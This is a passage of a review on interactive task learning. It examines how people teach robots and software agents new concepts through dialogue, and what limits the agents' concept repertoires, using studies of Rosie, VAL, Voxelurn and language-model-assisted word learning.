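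People also differed in how they taught. One finished in 46 turns and another took 223. A doctoral student in English literature started with examples of colours and shapes, then tested the robot on them, while a participant with a robotics background started by demonstrating how to build a whole wall. An agent that always asked questions in its own order would hinder at least one of them. The researchers suggest basing the dialogue on SharedPlans, a theory of collaboration in which each party tries to recognise the other's goals, but they didn't build such a system.

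Ten people teaching one simple task can't show how common each intention is. The researchers also made the teachers' job easier by telling them at the start that the robot knew nothing about the objects. With an agent that already knew some words, the teachers would have had to find out which ones.

### Measuring the mismatch

A teacher can also teach something by accident. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) studied this with a virtual robot that had to learn a puzzle similar to Sudoku. No row or column could contain two pieces of the same colour, shape or size.

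In each of up to 25 rounds, a participant showed the robot three pieces and wrote down, in at most ten words, what they wanted to teach. The robot saw only the pieces. Three blue ones taught it "blue", for example, and three of different shapes taught it "unique shapes". Participants had to discover this for themselves. A language model matched their written intentions to the concepts the robot could learn, and a separate program, the supervisor, calculated a mismatch score:

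*S* = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

A score of 0 meant a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch. If the robot learned nothing, the score was 1. The feedback used the average over all rounds so far.

One of the paper's examples doesn't fit this formula. A participant intends to teach different shapes and colours but shows three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only "unique colours". Richter and colleagues give this a score of 0.5, but the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0. Dividing by the number of concepts intended would give 0.5. As printed, the formula leaves out any concept the teacher tried and failed to teach, as long as the robot learned another intended concept.

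The researchers divided 150 participants into three groups of 50. The supervisor gave one group feedback based on the mismatch score, told another only whether the robot had learned anything in the last round, and gave the third no feedback. All participants saw the robot attempt the puzzle every five rounds. The last two columns below show average agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

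| Feedback | Teaching score, as a share of the maximum | "I have a correct mental model" | "I was frustrated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch score | 80.9% | 2.06 | 4.56 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 73.4% | 2.24 | 4.28 |
| None | 68.3% | 2.28 | 4.48 |

The mismatch group clearly did better than the group without feedback. Its advantage over the other feedback group is less certain, because the difference only just reached significance in a one-sided test and wouldn't have been significant in a two-sided test.

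Richter and colleagues also conclude that the mismatch score improved people's understanding, because the group given that score taught more concepts as the rounds went on. The participants' own answers don't support this. All three groups tended to deny having a correct mental model, and the mismatch group gave the lowest rating. Richter and colleagues suggest that the score worked because people weren't praised for accidental lessons, so they were less likely to persist with a bad strategy. If so, feedback can improve teaching even when the teacher doesn't understand why.

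Self-ratings are a weak measure of understanding, since people confidently misdiagnosed Rosie's failures. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes a more direct check. Participants teach a robot to lay a table while a second teacher, out of their sight, also trains it. The robot then states what it has learned, and participants must complete the sentence "The robot believes ..." in their own words before continuing.

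### What remained unclear to VAL's users

Most of VAL's 12 users felt they could phrase things naturally, but Lawley and MacLellan report that several were unsure what VAL modelled about the game and what it could do with that knowledge. One asked VAL to edit a step in its current plan, which it couldn't do. Another asked whether VAL would face an object after moving to it. VAL had no access to this information and gave a confusing answer. Two users said "I want to teach you to ..." only to announce a lesson, but VAL took it for a command.

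These teachers were experienced programmers, and throughout the session VAL displayed a list of the actions it knew. Other people would probably have found its limits harder to guess.

Zhou and MacLellan (2024), in *Improving Interface Design in Interactive Task Learning for Hierarchical Tasks*, later analysed 1,336 log entries from the same sessions. Five users had typed code-like instructions, such as "make(onion, pot)", which VAL parsed badly. They had some reason to think this would work, because VAL used the same form when it reported learning "cook(onion)".

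In the logs, users also sometimes gave correct instructions that taught VAL very little. Three users taught from the bottom up, starting with the smallest steps, which sometimes produced one long list of movements and key presses. VAL could repeat the list but had learned no intermediate action, such as putting an onion in the pot, that it could reuse in another recipe. Zhou and MacLellan propose that VAL notice such flat lists and ask what larger steps they belong to.

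VAL asked each user to check its interpretations about 45 times on average. One user found this helpful but tedious. The checks didn't catch every mistake, and users who noticed one late also had to undo the correct instructions that followed it. The proposed redesign asks for fewer confirmations and displays the learned steps as a hierarchy that users can edit directly.

### What better language understanding would fix

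Lawley and MacLellan argue that older systems work only for people in the lab who know the systems' peculiar syntax. Language models have largely removed the need for restricted English, and today's models are far better than those in VAL, but only some of the teachers' problems were about wording.

| Problem | What it concerns | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Rosie asks for "verb and parameter arguments" | Wording | A language model that asks in everyday English and interprets the reply |
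| VAL takes "I want to teach you to ..." as a command | Wording | A language model that can label a sentence as an announcement |
| VAL misreads "make(onion, pot)" | Wording | A better parser, or replies in ordinary English for users to copy |
| A teacher doesn't know what Rosie counts as "captured" | Knowledge of the learner | Access to Rosie's stored definition |
| A user asks which way VAL will face | Knowledge of the learner | Access to how movement works in the game |
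| A user asks VAL to edit a step | Knowledge of the learner | An editing function, or a clear statement that there isn't one |
| A user teaches a flat list of key presses | Knowledge of the learner | A request for the larger steps |

Even the problem with "I want to teach you to ..." came partly from VAL's design. VAL's procedure treats whatever the user types as steps to carry out, so even with a better model it might still look for a "teach" action. Rosie, despite its stiff English, already distinguished commands from other sentences.

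Letting teachers phrase things freely could make the agent harder to understand. When Rosie rejects a sentence, the teacher at least learns that there is a limit. An agent that accepts any phrasing gives fewer such hints. A language model without access to the agent's memory could also answer a question about "captured" with a plausible definition that the agent doesn't use.

A language model can help with this problem if it draws on the agent's own knowledge. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a robot that can respond to the question the wall-building robot couldn't answer. A language model interprets a question such as "Why can't you open the drawer?", and the system searches the robot's models for the reason. If the robot explains that it believes the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed.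 This works when the robot has a false belief about the scene. If the robot lacks a skill or can't recognise a type of object, the user may learn exactly what is missing but be unable to supply it, because that often requires an expert to add a new module.

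## How far the concept repertoire grows and what bounds it

A user can't always supply what a robot lacks through dialogue, even when the robot explains exactly what is missing. Researchers have measured how far dialogue extends an agent's concept repertoire by the number of concepts the agent acquires, the teaching effort saved on later tasks, and the number of new tasks the agent performs correctly.

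These measures can give different results. An agent that learns "trash" as a synonym for "garbage" gains a word but no concept. Rosie's error with "clear" in Kirk's experiment saved teaching effort but left Rosie with a wrong rule. One new verb, such as "fetch", can let an agent perform hundreds of new errands.

Counts of concepts are the hardest to interpret. Kirk reports that Rosie learned 60 games and thousands of actions, goals, failure conditions and terms. That would be more than 30 per game, so the total probably counts items again when Rosie relearned them in different runs.

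### Forty games in a thousand orders

Kirk and Laird measured teaching effort by the number of words needed to teach a game. They wrote lessons for 40 games and puzzles, and a scripted teacher taught all 40 in 1,000 random orders. Each time, Rosie learned the right goals, legal moves and failure conditions for every game. Knowing these does not ensure that Rosie plays well, and it can take a long time to solve a puzzle with many possible positions.

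The savings depended on what a game shared with the others. Kirk's longer account of the experiment gives the starting figure for Killer Sudoku, a version of Sudoku in which the numbers in some groups of squares must also add up to a given total.

| Game | What it shares with other games | Words needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five-Puzzle and Eight-Puzzle | The sliding move, "clear", "matched" and "adjacent" | As few as 31 when taught last |
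| Killer Sudoku | The rules of Sudoku, and the sums in KenKen | 239 when taught first, fewer than 80 when taught last |
| Frogs and Toads, and Blocks World | Only "clear" | Little change |

The average lesson became shorter gradually, but this doesn't mean that Rosie was becoming a better learner. A game gets cheaper to teach once Rosie has learned a related one, and the chance of that rises with each game. If a game has one relative among the other 39, the probability that the relative came earlier is *k*/39 after *k* games. If it has three relatives and any of them would help, the probability is:

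1 − [(39 − *k*)(38 − *k*)(37 − *k*)] / (39 × 38 × 37)

After 13 games, this gives 33% for a game with one relative and 72% for a game with three. When the researchers taught only three closely related games at a time, the savings appeared immediately. In the Sudoku group, the number of words fell to about a quarter. Groups of unrelated games showed almost no savings.

The scripts made this a favourable case. A program tracked every meaning Rosie had learned and removed it from later lessons. A human teacher would have to remember those meanings or ask Rosie about them, and would sometimes explain a word twice. The word counts don't include that extra effort. Kirk and Laird also made the descriptions and boards as similar as possible and gave no word two meanings, which ruled out interference. For example, Rosie's pieces were red in both Tic-Tac-Toe and Three Men's Morris, so "captured" could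 keep its definition.

The 1,000 orders also contained the same 40 games. A perfect score over 40,000 lessons is strong evidence that the order of teaching does no harm under these conditions, but weak evidence of how Rosie would handle a 41st game. The project's history is more informative about new games. Rosie could learn 11 games in 2014, 17 in 2016 and 60 by the time Kirk finished in 2019. Some of this growth came from programmers adding primitives and new ways of combining them, but Kirk reports that by the end, a new game often required no changes to the system.

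The longest test of whether an agent performs new tasks correctly is in Mininger and Laird's *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning* (2022). They spent 17 minutes teaching Rosie to guard a simulated barracks. It learned to inspect rooms, raise a fire alarm, and patrol until a relieving officer arrived. Rosie then guarded the barracks for 28 minutes, with some variations, and carried out 389 tasks without asking a question. Many of these must have been repeats, since a patrol revisits the same rooms. Rosie started with knowledge of the objects, people and locations, and its simulated perception made no errors.

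### A community that teaches one program

Rosie learns from one teacher at a time. In *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) had a community teach one program, Voxelurn, which builds structures out of coloured cubes. Voxelurn starts with a small programming language that includes loops, conditions and arithmetic. For example, "repeat 3 [add brown top]" stacks three brown cubes.

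Voxelurn finds the possible interpretations of a user's command, and the user picks one by its result. If Voxelurn can't parse the command, or the user rejects every interpretation, it prompts the user for a definition. The definition can contain other unknown commands, which the user then defines too, much as in Rosie's recursive procedure. One user defined "add palm tree" as a brown trunk of height 3, a move to the top of the tree, and leaves. Each of these had its own definition, and every chain of definitions ended in the original language.

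Voxelurn also generalises from definitions. If a user defines "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]", it replaces the colour, direction and number with slots, so it can interpret "add blue left times 5". A slot that covers too much of a phrase can give the wrong result. Suppose a user defines "add red left and here" as "add red left; add red". If Voxelurn turned all of "add red left" into a slot, "add blue left and here" would produce a blue cube on the left and a red one here. Voxelurn therefore scores different ways of dividing up the command, and also learns a cautious rule that replaces only colours, numbers and directions.

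All users shared the resulting rules, so a later user could build a palm tree without knowing how to define one. Voxelurn learned whose definitions tended to work and whose definitions each user preferred. Wang and colleagues prevented users from redefining the original language, because without this restriction "red" had come to mean many different colours.

Workers recruited online first had to copy a fixed structure, which tested whether they knew some of the original language. Over three days, 42 of them then built 230 structures of their own, including monsters, bridges and castles. Voxelurn started with fewer than 100 grammar rules and derived 2,817 from the 2,495 definitions these workers wrote.

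The new language accounted for 72.9% of all the commands people accepted and 85.9% of the last 10,000. Its share of the earlier commands works out to about 68%, so usage was still rising late in the experiment. The programs also became longer relative to the commands that produced them, which suggests that people were building on each other's more complex concepts.

The number of rules is a poor measure of new concepts, though. Many definitions were abbreviations, such as "l" or "<" for "select left", and others were alternative wordings. Even the more complex concepts were often single objects, such as a dancer, that users couldn't vary in size or colour. Some rules also generalised wrongly. The researchers paid bonuses to people whose definitions other users adopted, so the community probably defined more than it would have without them.

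### Whether dialogue can go beyond the primitives

A patient user could have built every one of these structures on the first day, by typing out the original commands in full. This suggests a general argument that dialogue can't take an agent beyond its primitives:

1. A teacher can convey a new concept only through a definition or an example.
2. A definition only combines terms that the agent already has.
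3. An example only marks out a region of a feature space that the agent already has.
4. Designers fix the feature spaces, and the ways of combining terms, before the first lesson.
5. Designers therefore also fix which concepts the agent can ever reach.

Rosie fits this argument well. Kirk and Laird list these primitives for their 40 games. An asterisk marks the kinds that earlier versions of Rosie learned from examples.

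| Kind | Primitives |
|---|---|
| Object types | block, location |
| Colours* | black, blue, brown, green, orange, purple, red, white, yellow |
| Shapes* | cube, cylinder, rectangle, sphere |
| Sizes* | tiny, small, medium, large |
| Spatial relations* | above, below, under, on, left, right, near, adjacent, diagonal, between |
| Labels | bank, card, destination, garbage, and five chess pieces (all except the bishop) |
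| Comparisons | equal to, the same, more than, less than, more or less by a given amount |
| Functions | counting, adding, multiplying, choosing subsets, reading an object's attribute, checking whether a number lies between two others |

The lists are short and fix the reachable concepts in advance, but they allow a huge number of combinations. A description of an object can include one of nine colours, one of four shapes and one of four sizes, or leave any of these out, which gives 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 descriptions. Nine of the spatial relations connect one object to another, so there are 250 × 9 × 250 = 562,500 descriptions like "a small red cube below a cylinder". Adding a third object to the chain gives about 1.27 billion. Some of these mean the same thing, since "below" and "under" are close to synonyms, but the number has no upper limit if descriptions can keep getting longer.

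Still, many concepts lie outside the set. Kirk lists 66 games and explains why Rosie couldn't learn 15 of them. Nine require knowledge or operations that Rosie lacks. Hangman needs a dictionary, Dots and Boxes needs the ability to draw lines, and a puzzle about measuring water with jugs needs a model of what pouring does. Another five involve kinds of tasks that Rosie's descriptions don't cover. In Nine Men's Morris, for instance, a player who gets three in a row immediately removes an opposing piece. The last, blackjack, had worked in an earlier version and needed repairs to the language. Rosie is limited by the form of its descriptions as well as by its list of primitives.

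A teacher can sometimes get around these limits by changing the environment. The knight's tour is a puzzle in which a chess knight must visit every square once. Rosie couldn't refer to past events, so it had no way to identify the knight it had placed most recently. Kirk describes a version in which the newest knight is red and Rosie replaces it with a black one when it moves on. Rosie can then identify the newest knight by its colour, without referring to past events.

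### Learned features and demonstrated actions

The claim that designers fix the feature spaces best fits agents like Rosie, whose designers chose colour, size and shape by hand. Many newer agents get their features from neural networks trained on large collections of images. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2026), groups of language-model agents invented words for pictures of imaginary creatures, rocks and artefacts. Each agent perceived the pictures through CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common space. In each round, two agents named the same picture and adjusted their vocabularies depending on whether their words matched. Every group reached a shared vocabulary, taking an average of 16 rounds for two agents with three pictures and 4,572 rounds for twenty agents with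 ten pictures.

Learned features greatly extend what an agent can name, since nobody had designed a feature for telling these creatures and rocks apart. But the researchers kept CLIP frozen, so the agents could only name distinctions that it already made. If CLIP had represented two of the pictures identically, discussion could not have helped the agents tell them apart. CLIP also associated some of the pictures with English words such as "rock" and "creature", so they weren't entirely new to it. An agent that retrained its vision network on its teacher's examples could gain new features during use.

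Designers can also limit the number of categories. In *Cross-Situational Learning with Bayesian Generative Models for Multimodal Category and Word Learning*, a robot learned words for actions, positions, objects and colours from 25 trials, with the number of categories set to five. It formed separate categories for bright green and dark green, and learned that "green" applied to both. *Using spoken words to guide open-ended category formation* (Chauhan and Seabra Lopes, 2011) takes an open-ended approach, using words to guide how categories form. Kirk and Laird place this work among methods that connect words directly to perception but need many training examples.

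Demonstrated actions may be an exception to the claim that a teacher can use only definitions and examples of things the agent can already represent. PUMICE's users could show it where to find a value in an app its designers had never considered. Similarly, a person could guide a robot's arm through a pouring movement that nobody had programmed. Arguably, though, the robot has only combined joint positions it could already reach, just as PUMICE has only combined taps and screen readings.

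This reply saves the argument but weakens its conclusion. If the primitives are joint positions and pixels, the argument rules out very little, because almost everything a robot does is a combination of them. It rules out much more if the primitives are concepts such as "pick up" and "red", but demonstrations and learned features can take an agent beyond those. A demonstration may also leave out part of the concept. To plan a solution to the puzzle, Rosie would need to know how pouring changes the water in each jug, and a recorded arm movement doesn't include that.

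### When no hypothesis fits a word

A language model might also extend an agent's concepts by suggesting rules the agent hadn't considered. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, Cordella and Cappelli (2026) tested this with invented languages.

The learner sees scenes that vary in shape, colour, motion and number of objects, and an informant describes each scene in the invented language. For every word, the learner starts with 32 hypotheses, each of which is one property or two combined, such as "red and fast". It discards a hypothesis that predicts the word when the informant doesn't use it, or fails to predict it when the informant does.

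Two of the words fit none of the 32 hypotheses. The informant says "nur" when a scene contains more objects than the previous one. "Gumo" describes a triangle scene with an odd number of objects or a circle scene with an even number. As evidence comes in, the learner eventually discards every hypothesis for these words. An empty list is a useful sign of unawareness that Rosie's lookup can't give once a word has a stored meaning. But an informant's mistake could also empty the list and cause a false alarm.

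When the list is empty, a language model uses the record of scenes and descriptions to propose up to five rules in a restricted formal language. A program rejects any rule that conflicts with the record. It then uses the surviving rules to predict the informant's answers in four new scenes, and accepts a rule only if the predictions are correct. The researchers ran this 30 times with each source of rules.

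| Source of new rules | Learned "nur" | Learned "gumo" | Success rate for the two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 72% |
| Hand-written list of 537 hypotheses | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 100% |

The program never accepted a wrong meaning, even though only about 11% of Haiku's usable proposals and 67% of Sonnet's fitted the record. A weak model therefore made the learner miss some words but didn't corrupt its vocabulary. The success rates also depend on the prompt and the program that reads the model's answers. Sonnet's rate for "nur" went from 30% to 0% and then to about 90% as Cordella and Cappelli changed them.

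This result doesn't refute the argument from primitives, because the designers' formal language could express both words before the model proposed anything. It already allowed comparisons with the previous scene and rules of the form "this or that". It could also compare numbers of objects, whereas the original hypotheses used only whether the number was odd or even. The hand-written list's perfect score confirms that a program could have found both rules without a language model, but the model found them without anyone listing the possibilities.

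Sonnet once proposed a type of rule that the formal language didn't allow, which crashed the program that checked its proposals. A system that could run and test such rules could go beyond the types its designers fixed, but it would still be limited to what its sensors record and would have to check a much wider range of proposals.

### What a finite number of questions can reach

An agent usually learns only a small part of what it could learn in principle. In Cordella and Cappelli's experiment, the meanings of all six ordinary words were among the learner's 32 hypotheses. Even with the best procedure and an informant who made no mistakes, the learner identified an average of 4.72 of the six words after about 60 exchanges and left the rest unresolved.

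In theory, five yes-or-no observations can single out one of 32 hypotheses if each observation halves the list. The learner needed more because it tested every meaning on new scenes before accepting it. These tests were much more reliable when the learner picked scenes on which its hypotheses disagreed. It then accepted no wrong meanings in 50 runs. With randomly chosen scenes and one fewer round of testing, it accepted at least one wrong meaning in 12 of 50 runs.

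A definition can be far more efficient than a series of yes-or-no questions. Finding one of Rosie's 1.27 billion descriptions of three objects would take at least 31 such questions if all the descriptions were equally likely, but a teacher who knows the right words can state it in one sentence.

The limit then becomes how many sentences a teacher is willing to say. Voxelurn's 42 paid users wrote an average of 59 definitions each in three days. A single user at home, writing ten definitions a week, would take almost five years to match the group's total. Sharing definitions between users relaxes this limit for general concepts, but owners still have to teach their robots facts about their own homes, such as where they keep the mugs.

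Computation is another limit. Kirk notes that Rosie slows down when a scene has many objects and relations, so Rosie learned Othello on a five-by-five board instead of the usual eight-by-eight. Rosie could represent the rules for the full board, but testing them would take too long.

### Keeping answers over long use

Growth also depends on whether the agent keeps what it learns. Rosie's stored definitions don't fade, and adding more of them has had little effect on its speed. Kirk taught Rosie 17 games in 3,000 random orders and found that its long-term memory grew more slowly as the games accumulated, because later games reused earlier concepts. In the worst case, Frogs and Toads, the average response time per sentence rose from about 83 to 92 milliseconds, a difference a teacher wouldn't notice.

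A larger vocabulary can also make commands more ambiguous. In Voxelurn's original language, each command had one interpretation. Over the whole experiment, commands had an average of 8.73 interpretations, which the system had to learn to rank. A definition someone wrote for one castle could still be a possible interpretation of other people's commands long afterwards.

*Ask to Evolve* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied retention directly, though for places rather than word meanings. Its navigation agent, EvoLife, can ask for directions or help. For each location, it stores relevant descriptions, images and dialogue, and it can update or retire these records. The researchers gave it 100 route-following tasks in simulated buildings under three conditions. In the table, path efficiency gives less credit for a success if the agent took a longer route than necessary.

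| Condition | Success with GPT-6 Astra | Path efficiency | Success with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit, no questions | 86% | 63.7% | 55% | 39.5% |
| First visit, questions allowed | 100% | 82.2% | 98% | 70.8% |
| Return visit with memory, no questions | 100% | 93.3% | 99% | 86.0% |

On return visits, the agent did at least as well without asking anything, and it took shorter routes. This clearly saved the guide effort, but the return visits repeated the same tasks, so they don't show that an answer helped with a different task. The agent also kept its images and place records from the first visit, so the experiment can't separate the value of remembering the guide's answers from the value of having seen the building.

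Sheng and colleagues also tested a real robot on three tasks over two days. On the first evening, it travelled about 87 metres from room 625 to a lift, asking for directions on the way, and then returned. The next morning, it loaded its saved map and found a glass office it had passed the day before. This is encouraging, but one night is much shorter than the months or years that a household robot would have to retain what it learns.

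Over longer periods, stored answers can become outdated. When the robot returned to room 625 on the first evening, the door it had left open was closed, so it asked someone to open it. A closed door is easy to see, but an agent may have no sign that a family has started using a word differently.
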